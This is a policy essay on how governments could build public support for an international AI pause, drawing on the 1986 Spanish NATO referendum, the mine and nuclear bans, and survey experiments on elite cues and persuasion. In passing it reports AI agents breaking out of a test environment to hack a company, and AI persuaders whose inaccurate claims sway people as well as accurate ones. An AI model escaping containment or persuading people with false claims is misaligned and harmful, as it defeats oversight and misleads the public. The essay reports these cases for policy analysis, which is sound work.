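The conditions probably helped, though perhaps less than their prominence suggests. El País' *Probable derrota del Gobierno en el referéndum de la OTAN* reported in February that Spaniards did not seem to trust the conditions. According to ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, 17 per cent of yes voters told CIS that the conditions were their reason for voting yes, which would be about 1.5 million people. González would still have won if all of them had stayed at home, and would have lost only if at least 71 per cent or so of them had voted no.

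Fear of what a no vote would do to the government seems to have mattered more. González appeared on television more often and dwelt on the consequences of defeat. ICIP says he wanted people to expect his resignation and a conservative victory. Spain had faced an attempted military coup only five years earlier. Two days after the vote, Brabo (1986) argued in *Un electorado maduro y reflexivo* that polls predicting a no had frightened Socialist voters into rescuing their government. The swing in the CIS polls in the final week fits her account.

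*Partisan voting in the Spanish 1986 NATO referendum* (1991) compares the results by area with those of earlier elections and also concludes that people were mostly voting on the government's general policy. It estimates that almost a third of those who had voted Socialist in 1982 voted against NATO. So most of González's supporters followed him out of party loyalty, but many did not.

The conservative leader, Manuel Fraga, supported NATO but told his followers to abstain, hoping to damage González. According to *A Surrealistic Referendum* (2014), NATO's secretary general, Lord Carrington, reportedly found it surreal that the alliance's supporters were planning not to vote while its old enemies campaigned for it. The state broadcaster, which had been hostile to NATO for years, backed González, and the opposition accused it of manipulation.

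The conditions achieved less than voters might have expected. Martínez Sánchez points out that parliament had already required the nuclear ban in 1981, and that a later agreement let American warships visit without saying what weapons they carried. The reduction in American forces amounted to one wing of fighter aircraft. Spain stayed outside the integrated command until 1999.

### The mine ban

In the 1990s, Canada and its partners campaigned against landmines, an easier cause to promote than NATO's missiles because landmines had little public support. But the existing talks on mines, held under a UN weapons convention, required consensus, and in May 1996 they produced rules that still allowed most anti-personnel mines.

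The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six charities and human rights groups founded in 1992, sought a complete ban and grew into a network of more than 1,000 organisations. Its members treated mines as a humanitarian problem because they harm soldiers and civilians alike, including children, and can kill for decades after a war ends. Surgeons, mine clearers and survivors made this case alongside diplomats, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in front of the cameras. The International Committee of the Red Cross also asked military experts to review how useful mines had been in past wars. They concluded that the benefit was limited and did not justify the injuries, which helped the campaign with defence ministries that celebrity appeals did not sway.

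In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, startled the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Austria wrote a draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997. To participate fully, governments first had to accept the aim of a ban. A two-thirds vote could settle disputes, so no single country could block the text.

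The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other delegations refused, and Bill Clinton did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. Even so, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999.

The Mine Ban Treaty has done a lot of good without the major powers. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and some of them, such as Italy, had been large producers. But the ban has been weakest where members border a powerful non-member. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, which is a member, and in 2024 the United States supplied Ukraine with some. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they wanted mines available against a Russian invasion.

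### The nuclear ban

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, modeled itself on the landmine campaign. It coordinated hundreds of groups, briefed diplomats from small countries, and gave survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests chances to speak. In December 2014, Austria hosted a conference on the human effects of nuclear war, where it launched a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. More than 120 states eventually supported the pledge. Austria and several others then got the UN General Assembly to open negotiations.

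All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from those negotiations. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against holding them. The Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed the government to go, was the only ally to attend, and it voted against the final text. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the treaty ignored the security reasons for nuclear deterrence and would not eliminate a single weapon.

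They have been right so far on the second point. Supporters reply that the world stigmatised other weapons before it got rid of them, and that the nuclear powers had done too little to keep their own promises to disarm. They can also point to small effects, such as when the large Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. But a campaign that works through shame reaches voters and shareholders in Washington, London and Paris far more easily than anyone in Moscow or Pyongyang. Opponents see this as a serious flaw, since the pressure falls mostly on one side.

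### What an AI campaign could borrow

NATO's twin decision suggests an option for a government whose voters fear pausing alone. The government could keep developing frontier AI while publicly offering to stop as soon as its rivals accept a halt with inspections. This would suit the Americans who told pollsters they don't want to fall behind China. But while undeployed missiles do no harm during negotiations, each year of further AI development adds to the danger the government wants to avoid, if the warnings about AI are right.

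González's referendum shows that a leader can reverse his position and bring most of his party along if he has a few years and offers some reassuring terms. An AI agreement could promise that medical research would continue, or that the pause would lapse if another country cheated. A government would be unwise to include hollow conditions like some of his, because inspectors and rival companies would be checking an AI agreement for years. It also can't count on people's fear of losing its leader, because that only sways those who want to keep him.

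The humanitarian argument against landmines is harder to apply to an AI pause. Campaigners could photograph people injured by mines, and laying no more mines would clearly reduce the number of injuries. The visible victims of AI so far are people such as the targets of hackers and scammers, and criminals could still use existing models to harm them during a pause.

### How much is a pause worth without the leaders?

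Giving up landmines made each country's own fields safer regardless of what Russia did, but a country that gives up frontier AI is still exposed to other countries' frontier AI.

In an invented example, two American companies and a Chinese one would reach a dangerous level of capability in 2029, 2030 and 2031, and a European one in 2033. If only Europe pauses, the first dangerous system still arrives in 2029. If each system independently carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, Europe's pause lowers the total risk from about 19 to 14 per cent. The example overstates what a coalition would achieve, because it places a quarter of the dangerous developers inside the coalition. Most countries that might join have none, so their promise not to build such systems would require little of them and change little, much like a promise by Austria not to build nuclear weapons.

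Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the company's American owner could move the work to California.

Unlike the nuclear ban's supporters, some middle powers control essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. A coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow frontier AI everywhere by restricting sales. But their companies would lose a great deal of money, and Washington could retaliate, since all three countries rely on American military protection and ASML's machines contain American parts. Other governments might not believe a threat to restrict sales, and a campaign for it would have to win over South Koreans and Taiwanese who earn their living from chips.

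### What middle powers could gain anyway

A coalition could pursue the more modest aim of setting standards. Companies that sell in many countries would usually rather build one product than several, so a coalition with enough customers could require safety tests and incident reports before a company can sell there. Axworthy's method would help, since governments that already agree can write a stricter text than a body where every member has a veto. Burnham has taken the opposite approach by choosing the G20, which includes the United States. If a coalition is small, a company might withhold its newest model, and voters might blame their own government.

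Middle powers could also share the work of testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise that most countries can't afford, and a joint programme could give their governments evidence independent of the companies and the US government. A conclusion reached by several institutes would also be harder to dismiss as the work of one prime minister's staff. The institutes would still need access to the models, which companies can easily refuse when no law requires it, as Anthropic reportedly did with the British institute. A coalition could make access a condition of selling to its governments.

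The least certain benefit of a coalition is pressure on the leading powers. Clinton would not sign the mine ban even when most of his allies did, and Trump has already told the UN that he rejects global control of AI. American voters and company staff might still listen to a coalition of friendly democracies, but Chinese citizens would hear only what their government let through. The coalition could at least have a text ready, with definitions and inspection methods its members had tried out, in case the leading powers changed their minds, as Soviet leaders did when they accepted the zero option about six years after it was proposed.

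## Whom does the public believe?

Most voters will never read an AI agreement, so they will judge it partly by who supports and opposes it. In survey experiments, experts with no party label have persuaded both Democrats and Republicans on issues that the parties weren't already fighting about. Voters also punish a president less for making a peaceful gesture if he has a reputation for being tough. The people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, and the public doubts them. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

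### Why the speaker matters

People can support a treaty they know little about. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) reports a Pew survey taken just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, which found that most Americans supported the treaty but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. People who know so little about a treaty often rely on an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader or party that helps them form a view.

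How informative a statement is depends on what the speaker knows and whether the speaker would have said it anyway. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that frontier AI is dangerously hard to control, and then the head of an AI company says that it is.

- If she thinks he would say so 60 per cent of the time if it were true and only 10 per cent if it were false, because the warning hurts his business, she should raise her estimate to 72 per cent.
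- If she thinks he would say so 50 per cent of the time even if it were false, because it makes his product sound powerful, she should raise it only to 34 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why people argue so much about the motives of those who warn about AI. A statement against the speaker's own interest is persuasive because few people would make it without a good reason.

### When experts can reach both parties

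Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments, each on a different foreign policy issue, in a 2012 American survey of about 2,000 people. On each issue, one group read only background information before giving an opinion. Three other groups also read the same statement of expert opinion, credited to "experts", to Democratic experts or to Republican experts.

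The table shows how many people agreed with the experts without the message, and how many percentage points each version added. Changes of 4 points or less could be due to chance.

| Experts' view | Respondents | Agreed without message | Unlabelled experts | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate over China's currency policy | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
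| | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Use the World Trade Organization more to settle disputes | Democrats | 19% | +16 | +20 | +4 |
| | Republicans | 13% | +23 | +23 | +34 |
| Limit greenhouse gases through "cap and trade" | Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| | Republicans | 18% | 0 | 0 | +11 |

Experts changed people's minds about China's currency, even when they came from the other party. On cap and trade, where the parties were already 40 points apart, experts with no party label didn't change opinion. Republican experts won over some Republicans but put off as many Democrats, even though most Democrats liked the policy.

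Guisinger and Saunders attribute this pattern to what people believed before they heard the message. Experts can persuade more people when few already agree with them, and they persuade people in both parties only when the parties' views are not far apart.

Opinion on regulating AI looks most like opinion on whether the military should invest in technology to use less fossil fuel, another issue the researchers tested. About 32 per cent of people did not already agree with the experts on military fuel, and the parties were 26 points apart. The figures were similar when Annenberg asked this summer whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The messages about military fuel had almost no effect, probably because most people already agreed with them. A government may therefore gain little from having scientists repeat that AI needs more rules.

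A pause with foreign inspectors could be more like the World Trade Organization question, on which 74 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans had no opinion beforehand. Experts could help a lot on such a question, at least until the parties take sides. Guisinger and Saunders point out that turning an expert view into a party issue is a good way to stop it from spreading.

Their results have some limits. Each version of a message reached only about 235 Democrats and 185 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed small effects. People also answered right after reading only one side. And experts did little to change views on military intervention in Syria, although Democrats and Republicans barely differed on it. Guisinger and Saunders repeated that experiment in 2013, when American air strikes seemed close, and the messages had almost no effect. They suspect people were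 tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. If people form views on AI from experience, such as losing a job to it, experts may find those views just as hard to change.

### The hawk who makes peace

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had been a fierce anti-communist, so few Americans suspected him of being soft on Beijing. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether hawks, leaders with a tough reputation, have this advantage.

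Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Participants read about an imaginary president in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. The president was either a hawk or a dove, and either a Democrat or a Republican. In half the stories he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and in the other half he changed nothing.

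The peaceful gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. People then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded with friendship, the hawk's approval rose, while the dove still lost support. People were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

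President Trump is the obvious candidate for Nixon's role on AI. He has attacked global controls, so voters who worry about falling behind China would find it hard to dismiss him as naive if he backed a pause. When Trump was preparing to meet North Korea's leader in 2018, Mattes and Weeks argued that he could benefit from the hawk's advantage, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical.

The experiment may understate how well a dove could do with an AI agreement. The president in the experiment withdrew troops without getting anything in return, whereas an agreement would also bind China. The experiment also measured approval of the president, and people can accept a decision even if they dislike the leader for making it. A hawk's reputation could also make the deal harder to reach, because Chinese officials might suspect a trick.

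### What a dove has to pay

A dove can still get a treaty approved but has to concede more than a hawk would, according to Kreps and colleagues. They base this on a mathematical model and a comparison of four arms treaties, not an experiment, and they focus on senators more than voters.

In their model, a country divides its resources between its military and everything else. A politician's satisfaction is

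(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share that the country spends on its military, *f* is the share that its rival spends, and *g* is how much the politician cares about being stronger than the rival. A hawk has a high *g*.

Suppose both countries spend 20 per cent of their resources on their militaries, and a treaty would cut that to 10 per cent. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 20 per cent. The table uses invented values of *g*, 1.25 for the hawk and 0.45 for the dove.

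| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.425 | 1.525 | 1.317 |
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

When a hawk signs the treaty, senators can infer that he expects the rival to comply, because he gains only if it does. They can infer much less from a dove's signature, because he wanted to cut military spending anyway and gains even if the rival doesn't comply. A president who thinks AI companies should stop even if China doesn't would have the same problem when asking the Senate to approve a joint pause.

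A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of a senator who understands the subject and is hard to please. Such senators can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still learn from the endorsement even if they know the president made concessions to get it, because an informed hawk would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. A moderate demand therefore suggests that the treaty is safe.

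Kreps and colleagues compare two treaties signed by Republican presidents with two signed by Democrats. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble winning approval. Jimmy Carter came close to winning support for SALT II with higher defence spending, but after a series of crises the concessions he needed to make became too great. Barack Obama won support for New START with nuclear modernisation. They write that the Democrat Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, but that he would have had to concede more to win support at home.

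Four treaties is a small sample, and each had different terms and came at a different time. But Mattes and Weeks found a similar disadvantage among voters, which makes the argument more convincing. For an AI pause, a suitable endorser might be a senator who has long argued for beating China, and the government might have to offer more money for cyber defence or tighter controls on chip exports in return.

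### What other people think

Voters may also listen to one another. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017) argue in *A Bottom‐Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* that cues from ordinary people are at least as strong as those from politicians.

The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* reports five experiments conducted with about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a foreign policy debate, such as whether to send more forces to Asia in response to China. The researchers varied which politicians supported the policy and whether other people in the survey did. In some versions, those other people shared the reader's political outlook.

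People consistently became more supportive of a policy when they learned that others supported it, and less supportive when they learned that others opposed it. Politicians' views mattered on some issues but not others, and Trump voters and people with little trust in government paid less attention to those views. People's existing beliefs about the use of force and America's role in the world mattered more than the views of either politicians or the public.

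This seems to conflict with Alley (2023), who concludes in *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances* that leaders have extensive influence over public support for military alliances. Alley divided each party into wings by how isolationist people were and how readily they favoured force. He counted leaders' influence as extensive if cues from people's own party changed minds in at least three of the four wings. They did, although some people's attitudes were rigid.

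The topics may explain part of the difference, since voters could learn more from a party's position on alliances than from its position on one military deployment. The cues also differed. Guisinger and Saunders gave people an expert's view along with a party label, while the invented articles mostly reported who was in favour. Adding a reason to a name could well persuade more people.

Two of the studies asked about the same obscure international centre, which settles disputes between investors and governments. In one, a message from unlabelled experts reduced Democrats' opposition to the centre's rulings by 11 points but had no clear effect on Republicans. In the other, Kertzer and Zeitzoff found that support rose significantly when people heard that others favoured complying with the centre. The Weatherhead Center does not give the size of that effect, so we can't tell which message was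 stronger.

An AI campaign can therefore use polls to change public opinion as well as to measure it. A government that publicises majority support for limits on AI may increase that support. Opponents can use other polls to weaken it, and they would have plenty to choose from, since support for a ban on stronger systems depends so much on the alternative offered. Neighbours and colleagues might persuade each other more than a poll result in a news story does, but the experiments didn't test conversations.

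### Who could speak for an AI agreement?

None of these experiments was about AI. Few researchers seem to have varied who delivers a warning about AI risk while keeping the words the same, so any ranking of possible messengers is partly guesswork. A government could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. It would need about 1,600 people to hear each messenger to reliably detect a 5-point difference between two of them. Comparing six messengers with a group that heard nothing would take roughly 11,000 people, fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

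**Elected leaders** can reach everyone, but a party leader may put off as many people as he persuades. Americans are also unusually doubtful that their government can regulate AI responsibly. A joint appearance by leaders of both parties would avoid some of the problem, as it did for the UN Charter. In Britain, Burnham might gain more from a Conservative publicly agreeing with him than from giving another speech.

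**Public testing institutes** most closely resemble the experts without a party label in the survey by Guisinger and Saunders. They can describe what a model did in a test, which is easier to believe than a forecast. But an institute that often appears beside a prime minister may start to look partisan, and could then lose the advantage of having no party label.

**Independent scientists** have expertise and don't answer to a minister, but they disagree in public. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that made modern AI possible. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed that fear, so voters can't simply follow the experts. Campaigns might do better to ask scientists about narrower points on which they agree, such as whether anyone can yet guarantee control of a much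 stronger system.

**Military and intelligence officials** are well placed to answer the argument about China. A retired general can say whether a pause would leave the country exposed and whether spies could detect cheating, but has no special authority on whether an AI system might escape human control. Presidents can often choose like-minded military chiefs, Kreps and colleagues note, so senators have reason to discount what serving chiefs tell them. Kreps and colleagues regard the chiefs' support as necessary for an arms treaty but not always sufficient. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 even though the chiefs supported it.

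**Religious leaders** can speak about human dignity without claiming technical knowledge. Pope Leo XIV told cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of the challenge AI poses to dignity, justice and work. Congregations are also groups of peers, so members would hear from one another as well as from clergy. But a pope can't say much about whether inspections would work, and people of another faith or none may not care what he thinks.

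**Unions** are natural messengers on job losses because they know how employers are using AI and their members may already trust them. Opponents would reply that a union is paid to protect its members' jobs. A union that supported a pause while accepting AI tools at work would be harder to dismiss.

**Company executives and departing employees** know things about unreleased models that other speakers can't learn without their help, but their motives are also the most disputed.

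### Warnings from the people who build AI

AI companies have warned about their own technology for years. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and on countries to cooperate.

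Critics say such warnings could benefit the companies that make them in several ways. A product that might threaten humanity sounds extremely powerful, which could attract investors and customers. Large companies can also absorb costly safety rules more easily than small ones, and in 2023 the AI scientist Andrew Ng accused big technology companies of using the fear of extinction to win rules that would hold back competitors. A pause could also keep rivals from catching up with today's leading companies.

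A company that is behind could gain too. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He was setting up his own AI company, xAI, around then. A pause would have helped him catch up, whether or not that was his reason for signing.

Defenders can answer that an AI company seeking profit would be unlikely to want a binding pause, because a pause would block the new models its investors are counting on. Companies also have less risky ways to advertise than telling customers that the product could kill them. Some of the best-known people giving the warning have much less to gain from it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a university professor.

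I'm not convinced that the companies' warnings are pure hype, mainly because people outside the companies give the same warnings. But it is reasonable to doubt the companies' proposed remedies, since an executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his firm. Voters can learn more from what a company accepts against its own interest than from its essays. By that standard, Anthropic's reported refusal to give the British institute its latest model before release counts against it. The company would be more credible if it supported a binding law that gave outside inspectors access to its own models.

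Employees who speak out differ from their bosses in that they risk annoying their employers. Those who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" also know the technology, but they still work in the industry, so critics can ask why they keep building something they consider so dangerous. They could reply that careful people should be involved in building it. That may be true, but their high pay also gives them a reason to believe it.

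The public believes people who resign from AI companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to press reports, he left before his shares in the company had vested, and so gave up money. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI after leaving, although he believed this could cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away.

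When an engineer gives up money to warn about AI, voters have more reason to think he believes the warning, but his sacrifice is much weaker evidence that he is right. He can be sincere and still misjudge a risk that nobody has been able to measure. People who leave are also not typical of their colleagues, since the most worried have the most reason to go. A few may be angry with a former employer or enjoy the attention.

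A government would do better to ask former AI company employees what they saw than how likely they think extinction is. These employees could tell a parliamentary committee whether managers ignored a failed safety test or released a model before its testers had finished. A testing institute with access to the model and its records could then check their account, so voters would not have to decide whether to trust the person who gave it.

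## How far can messages move opinion?

A message's persuasion effect is the difference in support between people who received it and similar people who did not. The effect is usually a few percentage points, and most of it disappears within a year. It is smallest in elections, where most voters have already picked a side, and larger on policies that people have barely heard of, such as an AI pause. That should help a government's campaign, but it helps the opposing campaign just as much.

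### Voters who have already picked a side

Political advertisements hardly change how people vote. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. They reported in 2020 that the average advertisement changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effect varied little with who sponsored the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised a candidate, or which party the viewer supported. A government therefore can't expect a cleverer advertisement alone to do much better.

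Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on contacting voters directly and added nine of their own. The average persuasive effect was zero in both sets. Contact a few months before an election seemed to have an effect at first, but it wore off by election day, according to Mother Jones's summary of the research.

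The exceptions are more useful to a government. Working America, a canvassing group linked to US trade unions, ran experiments early in the presidential race to learn which voters its conversations were persuading. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition, according to a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). Kalla and Broockman also found that contact can persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't follow a party label.

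An AI agreement currently looks more like a ballot measure than a general election, because opinion on it seems less tied to party, but that could change. In Fox News's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

In *On Deaf Ears* (2003), the political scientist George Edwards compared polls from before and after US presidents' speeches and found that opinion seldom moved their way. Ronald Reagan, a gifted speaker, never won majority support for aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Support for Bill Clinton's health plan fell from close to 60 per cent after he presented it to Congress in September 1993 to about 40 per cent by the following summer, after insurers and other opponents had campaigned against it. Edwards had no comparison group, so support might have fallen further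 without the speeches.

Public health campaigns have done somewhat better. A 2004 meta-analysis by Leslie Snyder and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies of American media campaigns about health. The correlation between a campaign and people's behaviour was 0.15 for wearing seat belts, 0.05 for smoking and 0.04 for breast and cervical cancer screening. If about half of people do the healthy thing, those correlations correspond to differences of roughly 15, 5 and 4 percentage points. Campaigns worked better when combined with enforcement, such as police fining drivers who weren't wearing a seat belt. But a pause might well face opposing campaigns from AI companies and a rival party, whereas hardly anyone campaigns against seat belts.

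### People who have no opinion yet

The first argument a voter hears about inspecting data centres may be all she has to go on, so it may sway her more than another argument about a candidate, which she will barely notice after hearing twenty.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose policies people had weak views on, because persuasion is easier to detect on such issues. Support moved by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, far more than a campaign advertisement achieves. But the researchers asked people immediately afterwards and had no group that read nothing, so 10 points is probably an upper limit for a message of this kind.

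Similar evidence about AI comes from a talk and discussion at Harvard University, where the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was again no comparison group, so a government should not expect to move the general public by 20 percentage points. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became only slightly more concerned after researchers gave them articles about AI safety, and the change could be due to chance.

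### How opponents can weaken support for a treaty

In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested how messages against the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons affect Americans' views. Some people read government arguments against the treaty, while others learned that particular groups opposed it. Both kinds of message increased opposition to the treaty, and official criticism on security and institutional grounds increased it most. None of the messages changed people's feelings about nuclear weapons themselves very much.

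Support for the treaty was therefore easier to weaken than the desire to eliminate nuclear weapons. In a later reply to researchers who had re-examined the experiment, Herzog and colleagues stressed that most Americans support eliminating nuclear weapons, even though messages can considerably reduce their support for this treaty.

The same researchers published a similar study of Japan in 2020. About 75 per cent of Japanese people supported joining the treaty, and a majority still did after reading their government's objections. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki have given people in Japan unusually firm views on nuclear weapons, and American views on an AI treaty are likely to be much less firm. Opponents of a pause could agree that AI is dangerous and still argue that China would cheat or that inspectors would miss secret training runs.

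### Terms that win support

A government can also raise support by changing the agreement itself. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, asked 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to judge hypothetical climate agreements whose terms varied at random. People were more supportive if an agreement:

- cost them less, which mattered most;
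- divided the costs according to a familiar idea of fairness;
- included more countries;
- imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets.

Overall support was lower in the United States, but people in all four countries responded similarly to these features, so one set of terms could suit several publics. In HuffPost's *How Can Countries Make Progress on Global Climate Policy?*, the researchers suggest that people see such terms as signs that an agreement will work and also like arrangements in which everyone contributes.

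Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, complicate the last explanation. They surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries do the same. People were much keener on enforcing cooperation by linking it to other issues, for example through economic sanctions. Both findings can be true, because a person may want many countries in an agreement without wanting her own country to give up if some refuse.

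Americans used to prefer a mutual ban on nuclear tests to stopping alone. That preference is a better guide to how they would see an AI pause than their views on emissions cuts, because a rival that kept developing AI could gain a military advantage. Support for a pause therefore probably depends more on whether other countries join than support for emissions cuts does.

But a conditional offer may do little to win over people in other countries. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions. A foreign government's climate pledge increased support for ambitious policy only when it was unconditional. If the same is true of AI, an American promise to pause once China does would reassure Americans but not change Chinese opinion. The American government could address this by pairing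 its conditional offer with a small unconditional step, such as publishing safety test results.

### Messages about AI risk

Few good experiments have tested AI risk messages, and most of those measured worry about AI or how much people liked a message. They show more about which arguments interest people than about how much a campaign could raise support for a pause.

Warnings about extinction don't seem to crowd out other concerns. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. A government can therefore mention both without one undermining the other.

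Extinction is still the least compelling theme to most Americans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had only modest appeal overall but did well with Trump voters and the oldest people, two groups that also care a lot about leading China in AI.

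This method ranks messages against one another, so even the top-ranked message might not change anyone's mind. It also gives little evidence of what people would want done. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A campaign about jobs might therefore get more attention than one about extinction but win few supporters for an international pause.

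A January 2026 test by the Institute for Family Studies also measured agreement rather than persuasion. The institute showed American voters quotes about AI without naming the speakers. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, followed by Republican senator Josh Hawley, a critic of technology companies.

In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about AI had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while a hopeful one did most to raise support for AI regulation in general. The hopeful message also made people more confident that regulation would work. A government that wants a treaty probably needs both kinds of message, since fear alone could leave people thinking that nothing can be done.

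Counterarguments can cancel the small effect of a risk message. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people estimated existential risk before and after reading arguments about it. The arguments alone raised the average estimate by 1.3 per cent, but when people also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate than raised it. The 1.3 per cent figure may be inexact because PulseAugur's account is machine-written. Estimates also depended on whether people typed a number or moved a slider.

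A real incident may be more persuasive than any argument. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced the quotations with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and conservatives now took catastrophic risk seriously.

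The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds and did not assign people to versions at random, so the story may not account for the whole result. The opposing script may also have been weaker than what a well-paid opponent would write. Even so, the result fits Lundgren and Tallberg's expectation that opinion on AI will respond to notable events, as opinion on nuclear energy has. Some conservative men in the groups worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. That is encouraging for a government planning a campaign, but it comes from a handful of people.

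None of these tests seems to have gone back to people months later, so nobody knows how long a message about AI risk lasts.

### When the persuader is an AI

Conversations with AI systems have produced some of the largest effects on political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first reported in June that AI systems were more persuasive than skilled humans. People rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

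The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including world champions, moved it by 8, professional canvassers by 7 and ordinary members of the public by 5. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. After a further eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, they still moved opinion 4 points less than the AI did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

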